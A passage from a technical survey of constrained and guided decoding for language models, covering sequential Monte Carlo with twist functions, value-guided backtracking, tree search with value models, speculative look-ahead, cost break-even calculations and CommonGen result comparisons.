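The program draws twice from these weights. It gets two winter stories 83% of the time, one of each 17% of the time, and two summer stories less than 1% of the time.

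The next example uses the two-state surrogate instead of the exact guide, and many particles instead of two. The surrogate estimates 0.23 after "summer" and 0.55 after "winter", and 62% of the particles are winter stories after the first word. The base model then finishes every story, and the program checks the results. Snow appears in 5% of the summer stories and 50% of the winter ones, and each story that passes gets a weight of 1 divided by its earlier estimate. The total weight is 0.38 × 0.05/0.23, or 0.08, for summer and 0.62 × 0.5/0.55, or 0.56, for winter. Winter now has 87% of the weight, which matches the target, because dividing by the previous estimate at each step cancels the error in that estimate.

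The correction only works if some winter stories are left to reweight. With two particles and the base model as the proposal, both particles draw "summer" in 36% of runs, and later reweighting cannot recover "winter". Even with the exact guide, a particle that survives the first word is a winter story only 60% of the time. More particles or a better proposal would help. If the proposal $q$ is the exactly guided distribution, one particle is enough.

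Statisticians call $g$ a twist function. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* notes that the choice of twist changes how much the weights vary but not the distribution that SMC approaches as particles are added. The weights vary least when the twist is the expected future success. For a yes-or-no constraint, this is the future-satisfaction probability, which is also the ideal guide. Nobody can compute it in general, so engineers write a twist by hand or train one, and a trained twist is a guide network used inside a search.

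In the example, weights of 0.09 and 0.91 make the two particles equivalent to about 1.2 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) bases its resampling on this effective number. After resampling, several particles may be copies of the same text. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) restores variety by revising particles with Markov chain Monte Carlo steps.

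### Masks and surrogates as proposals

SMC can also remove the bias that masking introduces. In an example from Dang and colleagues, the model writes three random bits, and exactly one must be a 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should be equally common, but a mask produces 100 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. With a mask as the proposal, the weight at each step is $a$, the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens, and a string's weight is the product of its step weights. The mask forces two bits of 100, which gives it a weight of 1/4, and one bit of each other string, which gives those a weight of 1/2. Multiplying each weight by how often the mask produces that string gives 1/8 for all three.

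Dang and colleagues compared three proposals within SMC. Locally constrained decoding (LCD) is plain masking. Globally constrained decoding (GCD) uses their mask that also respects the token limit. Probabilistic GCD (P-GCD) adds a hidden Markov model as a surrogate, so the proposal favours tokens that are likely, rather than merely able, to lead to success.

In a test of function calling, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received 1,000 requests, each with a list of available functions, and had to call the right function with the right arguments in at most 128 tokens. With four particles, LCD produced valid JSON 95.26% of the time, while GCD and P-GCD did so every time. Using sixteen particles raised LCD's rate only to 95.40%, probably because nearly every particle runs out of tokens on some requests. In a Python-like format, LCD's output was valid 98.12% of the time with four particles and 99.20% with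 sixteen, while GCD and P-GCD again reached 100%.

P-GCD also needed fewer particles to produce correct calls. With its larger surrogate, it was correct 70.5% of the time with four particles and 71.6% with sixteen, while LCD reached 69.7% with sixteen. The 1.9-point gap at sixteen particles is smaller than the share of invalid outputs under LCD, so validity alone could account for it.

The keyword test, with GPT-2-large on CommonGen, depended more on look-ahead. Dang and colleagues used the surrogate both in the proposal and as the twist, and P-GCD's sentences scored well above LCD's on BLEU with the same number of particles. LCD and GCD weighted particles only by the base model's probability for the text so far, so a particle that was drifting away from a keyword lost no weight until the mask had to force the word in. Beam search had the same weakness with the four story openings.

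For SQL, the model had to turn a question into a database query, which counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference. The table gives accuracy on 500 questions.

| Particles | LCD | GCD | P-GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

With one particle, P-GCD, the version with the surrogate, does worst. Dang and colleagues expected this because a single particle gets no correction from resampling. But the two masks don't get that correction either, so P-GCD's proposal must also start further from a good distribution than theirs. This is probably because its surrogate for SQL had only 1,024 hidden states and the nondeterministic automaton counts some queries several times. With four particles, these errors no longer matter much and P-GCD leads. With eight, its lead over GCD is less than one question.

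Going from one particle to four raised accuracy by 5.6 to 11.7 points, far more than any change of proposal did at a fixed number of particles. However, four particles require about four times as much generation as one.

### How small errors multiply

Rohatgi and colleagues study how a slightly wrong guide affects a program that uses it to reweight a single text, token by token. In their main example, the model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and the constraint forbids *c*. The chance of success is the same after an *a* as after a *b*, so the target uses both equally often. If the guide overrates every text ending in *a* by 10% but is otherwise exact, the program picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%.

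The effect is small over 100 letters, where the total variation distance from the target is about 0.19. The distance grows to 0.55 over 1,000 letters and 0.98 over 10,000, at which point the two distributions barely overlap, even though no single estimate was off by more than 10%. NADO's general error bound allows for this kind of growth, which a perfectly consistent guide would avoid.

In another of their examples, the guide's estimates lag one token behind. The guide gives every candidate for the next token the same score, so reweighting leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The estimates still show whether the previous token was a mistake, but the program can use that information only if it can delete the token.

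### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), allows this. At each step it either appends a token or deletes the last one, and it chooses at random among these moves in proportion to their scores:

$$\text{append } v:\;\; p(v \mid x_{\le t})\, g(x_{\le t}, v) \qquad\qquad \text{delete } x_t:\;\; g(x_{\le t})$$

If the guide is consistent, the scores for appending add up to $g(x_{\le t})$, its estimate for the current text, so the program deletes half the time. If the continuations look worse than that estimate, deleting becomes more likely.

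Suppose a two-word story must end in "snow", and the guide wrongly gives "summer" and "winter" the same 0.5 chance of success as opening words. Ordinary reweighting opens 60% of stories with "summer" and then has to write "snow". Under VGB, writing "snow" after "summer" scores 0.05 and deleting "summer" scores 0.5, so the program deletes it 91% of the time and chooses again. After "winter", both moves score 0.5. If the program stops at the first finished story, 79% of its stories open with "winter". If it keeps running and can delete from finished stories too, "winter" opens 87% of the finished stories it visits in the long run, which matches the target exactly.

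The main theorem assumes that the program can check finished texts exactly and that the guide's estimate for every partial text is within some constant factor of the truth. VGB can then get as close to the target as desired, even if the guide is wrong by a factor of two throughout. However, it is slower than ordinary generation, which takes $H$ steps for $H$ tokens. VGB's number of steps grows roughly as $H^2$, and the walk is at a finished text only about $1/H$ of the time, so getting an output takes on the order of $H^3$ steps. A refinement reduces this to $H^2$.

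Few trained guides will be within a constant factor of the truth on every possible text. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a second result that requires this only on average, over texts drawn from the target, and doesn't require an exact final check. Its guarantee is much weaker. With 32 tokens and an average error of 10%, it ensures that 90% of the texts the target would produce are at most about 18,600 times rarer in VGB's output. They also show that some weaker assumptions, such as a small absolute error, are not enough for any efficient algorithm to succeed. When the true chance of success is 0.001, for example, an absolute error of 0.01 is ten times the value being estimated. A low squared error in training is therefore not enough to show that the theorems apply.

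In the experiments, VGB stops at the first finished text, which saves time but can bias the result, as in the snow story. When Rohatgi and colleagues trained a guide for the three-letter task, VGB's output was closer to the target than the output of ordinary reweighting, and this advantage grew with length.

They also trained a small language model to write balanced brackets and gave it an opening unlike most of its training data. They compared VGB with methods that generate several candidates for each block of text and use the guide to choose among them. These methods were allowed up to 32 candidates per block so that VGB had no advantage in calls to the base model. No setting of those methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety, though some may have beaten it on one.

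The results for real text are less clear. In an experiment where a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer than ordinary reweighting to the target's mix of lengths, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods differed little in the types of object in the test cases or in how many test cases were distinct.

Backtracking can help even without a trained guide. In one task, the same Qwen model had to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". Rohatgi and colleagues set $g$ to $\alpha^{k}$ for a text that is valid so far and has $k$ tokens to go, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The program then deletes the last token with probability $\alpha/(\alpha + a)$, where $a$ is again the total probability of the allowed tokens. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the chance of deletion is 50% when $a$ is 0.9 and 90% when $a$ is 0.1, so the program tends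 to back out of phrases that leave few natural words without an "e". GPT-4o-mini judged these sentences more coherent than those from plain masking across a wide range of $\alpha$. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of VGB's benefits require extra computation.

### Particles compared with backtracking

VGB has to take its steps one after another, while SMC can extend all its particles at the same time. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a comparable guarantee for SMC. With $N$ particles, the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is at most

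$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C\,(D + 1)}{N}}$$

Here $C$ is the largest factor by which one token can raise the true chance of success. In the snow story, the word "winter" raises it from 0.23 to 0.5, a factor of 2.2. $D$ measures how far the guide's ranking of partial texts is from the correct one, and is zero for a perfect guide. Because $D$ is an average, it can be small even if the guide is badly wrong about a few texts.

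The guarantee is loose. For 32 tokens, $C = 2$ and a perfect guide, it takes about 205,000 particles to bring the bound down to 0.1. But Golowich and colleagues show that SMC can indeed need more particles for longer texts. When the base model proposes the tokens, the number needed can grow as the square root of the length even if the guide is perfect, for the same reason that two particles were too few in the snow story. They remove this problem by using the guide to accept or reject each proposed token before it joins the set. They also prove that with an imperfect guide, any method of this kind that doesn't look ahead needs more particles as texts get longer, though the number may grow very slowly.

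To test the theory, Golowich and colleagues had a language model with one prompt imitate the same model with another prompt. Both $C$ and the guide's error predicted how far SMC's output was from the target. But on the MATH-500 problems, less accurate guides often led to more correct answers. The researchers don't explain this result, so a guide's accuracy as an estimator can't yet be used to predict how well it will work in a search for correct answers.

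### Value-guided tree search

Tree search combines naturally with a trained guide, usually called a value model in this setting. In SEM-CTRL's tree search, the base model had to finish an output from every new node before the program could score it. *TreeThink* (2026), a software library for formal mathematical proofs, offers both this method and one in which a value estimate scores each candidate proof step without needing a finished proof.

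The value model needs examples of good and bad partial attempts, and the search can supply them. *Compile to Compress* (2026), also on formal proofs, starts with a random tree search and trains a value model on pairs of attempts from that search. The model then guides the next round of search, which supplies data for the next value model. The search picks nodes at random, favoring those with higher values, so it can still explore a branch that the value model scores too low.

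In *KARL* (2026), researchers at Databricks applied value-guided search to an agent that answers difficult questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. They first trained the agent with reinforcement learning, then kept its weights fixed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter value model on complete attempts, labeling every token with the attempt's final result, much as FUDGE does. At each step, the agent writes two candidates, such as two search queries, and the program keeps the one the value model scores higher. The program repeats the whole process several times and chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the value model's scores.

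With 17 such runs, accuracy on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark rose from 59.6% to 70.4%. The weighted vote did better than an ordinary majority vote, so the value model's scores contained useful information. Returning the single highest-scored answer did worse than voting, as expected if the value model sometimes overrates a wrong answer.

A simpler method came within 0.9 points of the guided runs, a gap of about two of the 230 questions. A version of the agent trained on two tasks made 20 independent attempts and then read its own answers to write a final one, which raised its accuracy from 58.5% to 69.5%. The comparison also doesn't control for compute, because 17 guided runs with two candidates per step generate about as much text as 34 ordinary attempts.

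### Comparisons at equal compute

On MATH-500, Golowich and colleagues gave SMC and best-of-N 32 texts each and ran each method 100 times per problem. SMC was more accurate on most of the problems. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since SMC also runs its guide on unfinished texts.

*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) ranks partial outputs without training a value model. The program generates several 100-token openings for a maths solution, finishes each one repeatedly and scores the solutions with a reward model. It then uses the rest of its budget to finish the most promising opening more times. In one setting with a budget of 300 solutions, it finished three openings 40 times each, then finished the best of them another 180 times.

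The method scores each opening by how good its best solution is likely to be after many more attempts, which it predicts by fitting a bell curve to the highest rewards seen so far. At a budget of 500, choosing openings by average reward instead lowered the total score from 91.2 to 61.5. A search that keeps only its best result benefits from openings that occasionally produce an excellent outcome, even if their average is low. For a yes-or-no constraint, both criteria favor the same opening, because the one with the highest success rate is also the most likely to succeed at least once.

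Li and colleagues compared this search with best-of-N on the AIME 2024 competition, using 1,000 solutions per problem and summing the reward model's scores. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 120.2 with the search and 92.9 with best-of-N, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 256.0 with the search and 247.1 with best-of-N. A search for high rewards can raise these sums without producing more correct answers. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives a best-of-N score of 337.9 for the same Qwen model, exam and budget. Li and colleagues didn't compare their sampled continuations with a trained value model.

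The closest comparison between a trained value model and a wider search comes from product recommendation. *Spend Search Where It Pays* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that writes each recommended product as a code of three tokens. The search adds branches where the value model predicts a high reward and the language model is unsure of the next token. The paper compares this method with beam search at four budgets, from 33 to 129 tokens processed by the language model. On office products, the value-guided search at the smallest budget often matched or beat beam search with three or four times that budget.

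Those budgets applied during training, when the language model learned from the candidates each search found, so the result partly reflects better training. Jiang and colleagues also kept a trained model fixed and changed only the search. The customer's actual next product was among the top ten recommendations 17.5% of the time with value-guided search and 16.8% with beam search. On industrial products, the figures were 16.4% and 16.1%.

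## Training cost and cost per output

Whether a trained guide or surrogate is cheaper than search depends on how many outputs the user needs. The total cost of $N$ outputs is

$$\text{total} = T + N c$$

where $T$ is the one-time training cost and $c$ is the cost of each output. If an untrained method costs $c'$ per output, the trained one becomes cheaper after $T/(c'-c)$ outputs. If $c'$ is no larger than $c$, the training never pays for itself in computing time, and only better outputs can justify it.

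### What triggers new training

The formula counts $T$ once, but a new requirement or a new base model can mean paying it again.

| Method | More constraints of the same kind | New kind of constraint | New base model | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking and look-ahead search | No training | No training, but a new checker or grammar | No training | No training, but automata need rebuilding |
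| Constraint guide (NADO) | No training | New guide | New guide | New guide |
| Reward guide | No training to rebalance existing rewards | New guide for a new reward | Often no training | New guide if it scores the vocabulary directly |
| Surrogate (Ctrl-G) | No training | No training if an automaton can express it | New surrogate | New surrogate |

NADO's guide is specific to one base model, but several reward guides have worked with more than one. Xu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter guide for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They could then change the balance between the two at generation time, even with a 65-billion-parameter base model. The reinforcement-learning method they compared this with must retrain the language model for each new balance.

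Researchers have often trained a new surrogate for each task, although in theory one per base model is enough. Dang and colleagues used the same Llama model for function calls and for SQL, but trained a separate surrogate for each. For Ctrl-G's text-editing test, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on 3,000 examples of story continuation, then trained the surrogate on the fine-tuned model's stories. A hidden Markov model is probably too simple to imitate everything a general chat model can write, so it helps to train it on the kind of text it will guide.

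Soft attributes require a little extra training. *TRACE Back from the Future* describes adapting one surrogate to 76 fictional characters by training a word-by-word classifier for each. This took about three seconds and a few hundred examples per character.

*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) presents a way to mix the predictions of models with different vocabularies, but the method makes generation 4.6 to 6.6 times slower in its default setting. A budget setting makes generation about 2 times slower and keeps about 80% of the safety.

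### What access each method needs

Most of these methods need the base model's next-token probabilities. Anyone running an open model has them for the whole vocabulary, but many commercial interfaces return them for only the few most likely tokens, or not at all. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2024) tested only open models for this reason.

A short list of top tokens is enough for a guide such as Deng and Raffel's, which rescores only the most probable candidates. It isn't enough for a mask or a surrogate that has to force in an improbable word, because that word may not be on the list. NADO needs the base model's full next-token distribution in both training and decoding. It doesn't need the weights, and in that sense it treats the base model as a black box, as Meng and colleagues say.

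Methods that choose among longer pieces of text need less access to the model than token-level methods. Best-of-N needs only finished answers from the model. The block version of Controlled Decoding also needs an interface that can continue a partial answer.

### What look-ahead costs

Nakshatri and colleagues measured the cost of a simplified form of look-ahead search. For each new token, the base model continues each of its three most probable candidates by three tokens in a CommonGen task, or by five when the goal is a harmless reply. A reward function then scores the results. The search therefore generates 9 or 15 extra tokens for each one kept. The measured costs were close to those numbers, at 8.62 to 9.0 times the cost of greedy decoding for CommonGen and 13.98 to 15.35 times for harmless replies.

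These ratios count model calls, so they overstate the waiting time when a processor has room to run the candidates side by side. Xu and colleagues' timings suggest how large the difference can be. They generated 128 tokens on one graphics processor (GPU) with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size:

| Method | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|
| GenARM | 7.28 |
| ARGS | 7.74 |
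| CARDS | 87.09 |
| Transfer-Q | 130.53 |

Transfer-Q, the look-ahead method, generates about 200 extra tokens for each one it keeps, but took only 18 times as long as GenARM, probably because its ten continuations ran in parallel. The full NeuroLogic A\*esque search can be much slower than any of these. In Zhang and colleagues' GeLaTo experiments, it took roughly 10 seconds per CommonGen sentence with a GPT-2-large model trained on the task, and 8 to 10 minutes with one that had not learned to use the keywords.

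### Speculative look-aheads

Most of the cost of look-ahead comes from running the large model on text that the search will throw away. Nakshatri and colleagues give that work to a draft model, a much smaller model from the same family. They borrow from speculative decoding, in which a draft model writes several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

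1. The draft model writes three or five tokens.
2. The base model checks them in one pass. The program keeps the tokens before the first position where the base model would have chosen differently.
3. A reward function scores the kept tokens, for example by the share of required words that have appeared.
4. If the base model accepted enough of the draft and the score is high enough, the kept tokens join the output.
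5. Otherwise, the program takes the base model's three most probable next tokens, has the draft model continue each one, and picks the token whose continuation scores best.

In most settings, if the base model rejected much of the draft, the program first tries the base model's top token. It does the three-way comparison only if that token's continuation scores badly.

When step 4 succeeds, one run of the base model can produce several tokens. With a 13-billion-parameter OPT model and a draft model one-hundredth its size, generating harmless replies took 0.56 base-model calls per token. Including the draft model's calls, the total computation was 1.2 times that of greedy decoding.

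The table gives costs as multiples of greedy decoding. The percentages are the share of CommonGen sentences with every required word, or the share of replies that a safety classifier judged harmless.

| Base model and draft model | Task | Greedy | Full look-ahead | Speculative look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B, 125M | Words | 60.8% | 93.1% at 8.6× | 79.8% at 1.6× |
| Bloomz 7.1B, 560M | Words | 88.3% | 96.4% at 8.9× | 92.5% at 2.6× |
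| Qwen1.5 7B, 1.8B | Words | 85.7% | 96.2% at 9.0× | 93.7% at 3.0× |
| OPT 13B, 125M | Harmless replies | 80.3% | 91.8% at 14.7× | 87.9% at 1.2× |
| Bloomz 7.1B, 560M | Harmless replies | 72.1% | 87.6% at 14.0× | 82.2% at 4.3× |
| Qwen1.5 7B, 1.8B | Harmless replies | 91.8% | 97.2% at 15.4× | 95.7% at 2.5× |

The loss in constraint satisfaction was small for Qwen, as Nakshatri and colleagues say, but on required words OPT lost 13 of the 32 points that full look-ahead had gained. The time savings also don't always come from speculation. A simpler version, in which the draft model writes every look-ahead and the base model only proposes candidates, took 1.6 times as long as greedy decoding for OPT on required words. That was the same as with speculation, and the simpler version succeeded slightly more often (81.7%). Speculation helped more with OPT's harmless replies, where it reduced the time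 from 2.1 to 1.2 times that of greedy decoding and lost about two points.

The method requires a draft model that shares the base model's vocabulary, and its thresholds have to be tuned for each pair of models and each task. The researchers used 200 word sets and 100 conversations for this tuning. They didn't test the method on batches of texts. They also counted a pass that checks five tokens as a single call, which is reasonable on an idle processor but less so on a busy one.

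### What guides cost

Meng and colleagues estimate that decoding with NADO takes at most twice as long as decoding with the base model alone. For keywords, it should take well under twice as long, because the guide had only 4 layers, compared with 36 in the base model, GPT-2-large.

Training the guides also takes modest resources. The translation guide was trained on 80,000 sampled translations with a single consumer graphics card. The keyword guide used 32 samples per set of keywords, or about a million in total if it used all 32,651 sets in CommonGen's training data. Meng and colleagues don't give training times. Dang and colleagues drew two million samples from an 8-billion-parameter model in about two GPU-hours, and at that rate 80,000 samples would take about five minutes on one GPU. Sampling therefore takes little compute unless the base model rarely succeeds.

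For reward guides, Deng and Raffel calculated the cost of decoding relative to the base model alone:

| Guide | GPT-2 Large as base model | LLaMA 65B as base model |
|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 1.9× | 1.01× |
| DExperts | 3.0× | 1.02× |
| Deng and Raffel's method | 3.4× | 1.03× |

The guides stay the same size while the base model grows about ninetyfold, so their share of the computation becomes very small. But calculated figures like these probably underestimate the time needed. Nakshatri and colleagues measured the speed of their draft models and found that a Qwen model with a fourteenth of the larger model's parameters was only about three times as fast, while an OPT model with a hundredth of the parameters was 13 times as fast. Every step has overheads that don't shrink with the model. Deng and Raffel also acknowledge that storing the guide's calculations for each candidate uses memory and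 reduces the number of tokens a GPU can produce.

Measured slowdowns are larger. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) compares methods that use a second model to make a specialised model safer. On coding questions, two token-level methods, BlendIn and Nudging, took 2.8 and 7.0 times as long as the base model alone. BlendIn calls the base model separately for every token, or about 270 times per answer. The paper's own method took 1.3 times as long because it uses the second model at most twice per answer. However, it needs access to the base model's internal representations because it changes them. In the *ALIGNBEAM* tests, the slowdown from proxy-tuning was in the same range as that from *ALIGNBEAM*'s default setting.

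The guide in Mudgal and colleagues' experiments started from the same small PaLM 2 model as the base model, so token-by-token control should take about twice the computation. With blocks, the method generates about as much text as best-of-N for the same number of alternatives, but a user can start reading once the program has chosen the first block, whereas best-of-N has to finish every answer first.

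### What surrogates cost

Dang and colleagues published the most complete figures for a surrogate. Sampling the training data from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 2 hours on an H100 GPU, and training took another 0.2 to 3 hours, depending on the surrogate's size. They then timed function calls in batches of 16:

| Method | Time per token | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.69 ms | 1.00× |
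| Plain mask | 1.83 ms | 1.08× |
| Length-aware mask | 1.86 ms | 1.10× |
| Surrogate with 1,024 hidden states | 5.26 ms | 3.11× |
| Surrogate with 4,096 hidden states | 8.23 ms | 4.87× |
| Surrogate with 16,384 hidden states | 17.30 ms | 10.2× |

The largest surrogate alone needs about two million arithmetic operations per token, thousands of times fewer than the base model. Combining it with the constraint causes the slowdown, because the program has to track every pairing of a hidden state with a transition in the automaton. The system in *TRACE Back from the Future* has no automaton and took about 1.1 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, though with smaller base models.

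Zhang and colleagues found that Ctrl-G's time per token grows in proportion to the size of the automaton but not with the length of the text. The base model's time per token does grow with length, so the guide model takes up a smaller share of the total time in long outputs. However, each of their text-editing results took far more computation than a single generation, because they generated 128 candidates per request and kept the most probable. They did the same for the models they compared with Ctrl-G.

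### When a surrogate repays its training

Suppose look-ahead takes ten times as long as unconstrained decoding, or 16.9 ms per token, and the smallest surrogate takes 5.26 ms. The surrogate saves 11.64 ms per token. Its 2.2 GPU-hours of preparation are 7.92 million milliseconds, so it repays them after

$$\frac{7{,}920{,}000}{16.9 - 5.26} \approx 680{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

or about 5,300 outputs of 128 tokens. At that point, both methods have used 3.2 GPU-hours. A busy service would pass it quickly, but someone who needs a few hundred outputs would do better with search.

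This calculation combines figures from different set-ups. The surrogate's times come from timing function calls on an H100, while the factor of ten is a round number based on Nakshatri and colleagues' call counts for older models, other tasks and other hardware. The calculation also assumes that both methods produce equally good outputs and leaves out the engineers' time.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the surrogate and how slow the look-ahead is. The next table compares each surrogate with look-ahead that takes 3, 10 and 15 times as long as unconstrained generation. Dang and colleagues don't give a separate training time for the middle surrogate, so its figures are ranges.

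| Hidden states | Preparation | Against 3× look-ahead | Against 10× | Against 15× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.2 GPU-hours | Never | 680,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 4,096 | 2.2 to 5 GPU-hours | Never | 0.9 to 2.1 million | 0.5 to 1.1 million |
| 16,384 | 5 GPU-hours | Never | Never | 2.2 million |

The largest surrogate is slower than tenfold look-ahead, so its disadvantage grows with every output. It was also only slightly more accurate than the smallest surrogate on function calls, so the smallest is the sensible choice there. Speculative look-ahead took about three times as long as greedy decoding in several of the tests above. At that speed, no surrogate in the table would save enough time to make up for its training, however many outputs it produced. A surrogate would then be worth training only if it satisfied the constraint more reliably.

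Batch size matters even more, and Dang and colleagues timed only batches of 16. An H100 needs about 5 ms just to read an 8-billion-parameter model from memory at the usual 16-bit precision, so their 1.69 ms must be the time for one step divided by 16, which means a step takes about 27 ms. A single text would probably take nearly as long per step, because the GPU has to read the same weights for one text as for sixteen.

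Larger batches, however, reduce the time per token. Generating the two million training samples took two GPU-hours with vLLM, a program built for fast generation. If the samples averaged 64 tokens, each token took about 0.056 ms, a thirtieth of the time in the timing test. The table shows how the break-even point changes for the smallest surrogate. The surrogate's time in the first row was measured, and the other rows are estimates.

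| Setting | Look-ahead, per token | Surrogate, per token | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 16 | 16.9 ms | 5.26 ms | 680,000 tokens |
| One text, look-ahead calls one after another | 270 ms | 84 ms | 43,000 tokens |
| One text, three candidates in parallel | 108 ms | 84 ms | 330,000 tokens |
| Large batches, surrogate still 3.11× slower | 0.56 ms | 0.18 ms | 20 million tokens |
| Large batches, surrogate still adds 3.57 ms | 0.56 ms | 3.6 ms | Never |

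The last two rows differ only in whether larger batches speed up the surrogate's own work. They could if many requests share one constraint, because the program can then reuse the backward calculation. A speedup is less likely when every request has its own automaton, as with function calls where each user supplies a different list of functions.

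## How often constraints are met, with prompting as the baseline

Researchers have tested search, trained guides and surrogates on CommonGen with the same base model, GPT-2-large. These results are the closest to a direct comparison, although they come from several teams. BLEU-4 is the BLEU score for sequences of up to four words, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The third column shows whether the base model had been fine-tuned to turn a list of keywords into a sentence.

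| Method | Type | Keywords in fine-tuning | Data | Success rate | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Guide | Yes | Test | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| NADO | Guide | Yes | Development | 88.8% | 30.8 |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque | Look-ahead search | Yes | Test | 97.9% or 98.8% | 28.2 |
| GeLaTo | Surrogate | Yes | Test | 100% | 34.1 |
| GeLaTo | Surrogate | No | Test | 100% | 29.0 |
| Ctrl-G | Surrogate | No | Test | 100% | 31.5 |

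The figures come from two papers by Zhang and colleagues, GeLaTo and, a year later, Ctrl-G. The surrogates reach 100% by construction, so only a programming error could have lowered their score.

FUDGE's 47.0% is probably not a fair test of the method. Meng and colleagues left FUDGE out of their comparison because it learns from failed texts as well as successful ones, and CommonGen supplies no failed ones. They report that a fine-tuned GPT-2-large with ordinary sampling and no guide covered 82.2% of the test concepts, with a BLEU-4 of 24.7. If that model misses concepts independently, it includes all of them 46% of the time for sets of four and 38% for sets of five. FUDGE's 47.0% is close to these estimates for the unguided model, so this version of the guide seems to have had very little effect.

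### From coverage to success

The same coverage can go with different success rates. Take 100 sentences that need four concepts each. At NADO's coverage of 97.1%, 11.6 of the 400 concepts are missing. If each failed sentence lacks one concept, 11.6 sentences fail and the success rate is 88.4%. If each failed sentence lacks all four, only 2.9 fail and the success rate is 97.1%. With coverage $c$ and $n$ concepts per sentence, the success rate $s$ has to satisfy

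$$1 - n(1-c) \;\le\; s \;\le\; c$$

NADO's 88.8% is near the bottom of this range, so nearly every failed sentence lacked just one concept. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of $0.971^4$, or 88.9%, which assumes independent misses, because two independent misses rarely occur in the same sentence. The development set also contains sets of three and five concepts, for which the same calculation gives 91.5% and 86.3%.

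The published success rates for A\*esque are higher than its published coverage, which is impossible within a single set of measurements because a sentence with all its concepts also has full coverage. Lu and colleagues measured coverage at 97.8% and published no success rate. Zhang and colleagues reran the method for the GeLaTo paper, got a success rate of 97.9% and printed it beside the original coverage. The Ctrl-G paper gives a success rate of 98.8%, or about 13 more of the 1,497 test sentences than in the GeLaTo paper.

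If 2.1% of sentences fail and each of those lacks one concept, coverage should be about 99.5%. Either the rerun produced better sentences or the two teams counted different word forms as matches. Lu and colleagues reduced each word to its dictionary form, which would normally keep "snowy" separate from "snow", whereas the Ctrl-G paper lists "snowy" as an accepted form of "snow". By Lu and colleagues' count, the success rate must be between 89% and 97.8%, and would be around 90% if misses are independent.

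This makes A\*esque's lead over NADO hard to estimate. Zhang and colleagues reran both methods and found a nine-point gap, which is real if they used the same checker and reproduced both methods faithfully. But the coverage figures reported by each method's developers differ by only 0.7 points.

### Different data and different base models

NADO's row comes from the development set and the other rows from the test set, where each input has four or five concepts. If NADO had the same coverage on the test set and missed each concept independently, its success rate there would be 86% to 89%. The choice of data matters little for BLEU-4, since GeLaTo's and Ctrl-G's scores differ by at most 1.3 points between the two sets.

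The base models differ more. The papers call a base model "unsupervised" if it never saw keywords in training, but Lu and colleagues use GPT-2 with no fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues fine-tune GPT-2-large on CommonGen's own sentences without the keywords. That fine-tuning teaches the model the style that raises BLEU scores. Without it, A\*esque still reached a BLEU-4 of 28.6, almost level with GeLaTo's 29.0, so listing both results as "unsupervised" makes the search look weaker than it was.

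Meng and colleagues measured how much the base model contributes to coverage. Without a guide, the model trained only on the sentences included 8.5% of the concepts, and the one trained with keywords included 87.0%. NADO raised coverage to 96.1% and 97.1%, respectively. For the model trained only on sentences, much of the gain came from the warm-up on sentences already known to be valid, which by itself brought coverage to 79.7%.

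GeLaTo's quality scores also depend on a wide beam search. Zhang and colleagues kept 128 partial sentences at a time and used GPT-2-large to pick the most probable finished sentence. BLEU rose steadily as the beam widened, although GeLaTo already beat the earlier methods at a width of 16.

### How good the sentences are

InsNet is a model that starts from the keywords and inserts words between them. Like the surrogates, it includes every concept, but its BLEU-4 is only 18.7.

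The fairest comparison of quality is between NADO and GeLaTo on the development set, where both used a GPT-2-large trained with keywords. GeLaTo's BLEU-4 is 34.0 and NADO's is 30.8. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate the sentences from 1 to 3:

| Method | Concepts included | Plausibility | Language quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large alone | 2.47 | 2.52 | 2.65 | 2.28 |
| NADO | 2.71 | 2.54 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
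| GeLaTo | 2.73 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 2.60 |

Zhang and colleagues write that GeLaTo performs best on every measure, but NADO scored slightly higher on plausibility and language quality. GeLaTo led by three points in BLEU, but readers barely noticed a difference. Both methods clearly improved on the base model, mainly by including the concepts.

Ratings from different studies are not comparable. A fine-tuned GPT-2-large with no guide scored 2.28 overall here but 2.37 in Meng and colleagues' study, where NADO scored 2.47 and sentences written by people scored 2.56. That narrow range makes it hard for any method to stand out. Lu and colleagues' raters gave A\*esque 2.59 with the fine-tuned model and 2.70 with off-the-shelf GPT-2. Fine-tuning helps a model imitate CommonGen's sentences but apparently doesn't make the model's sentences better to read.

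### Prompting in 2024

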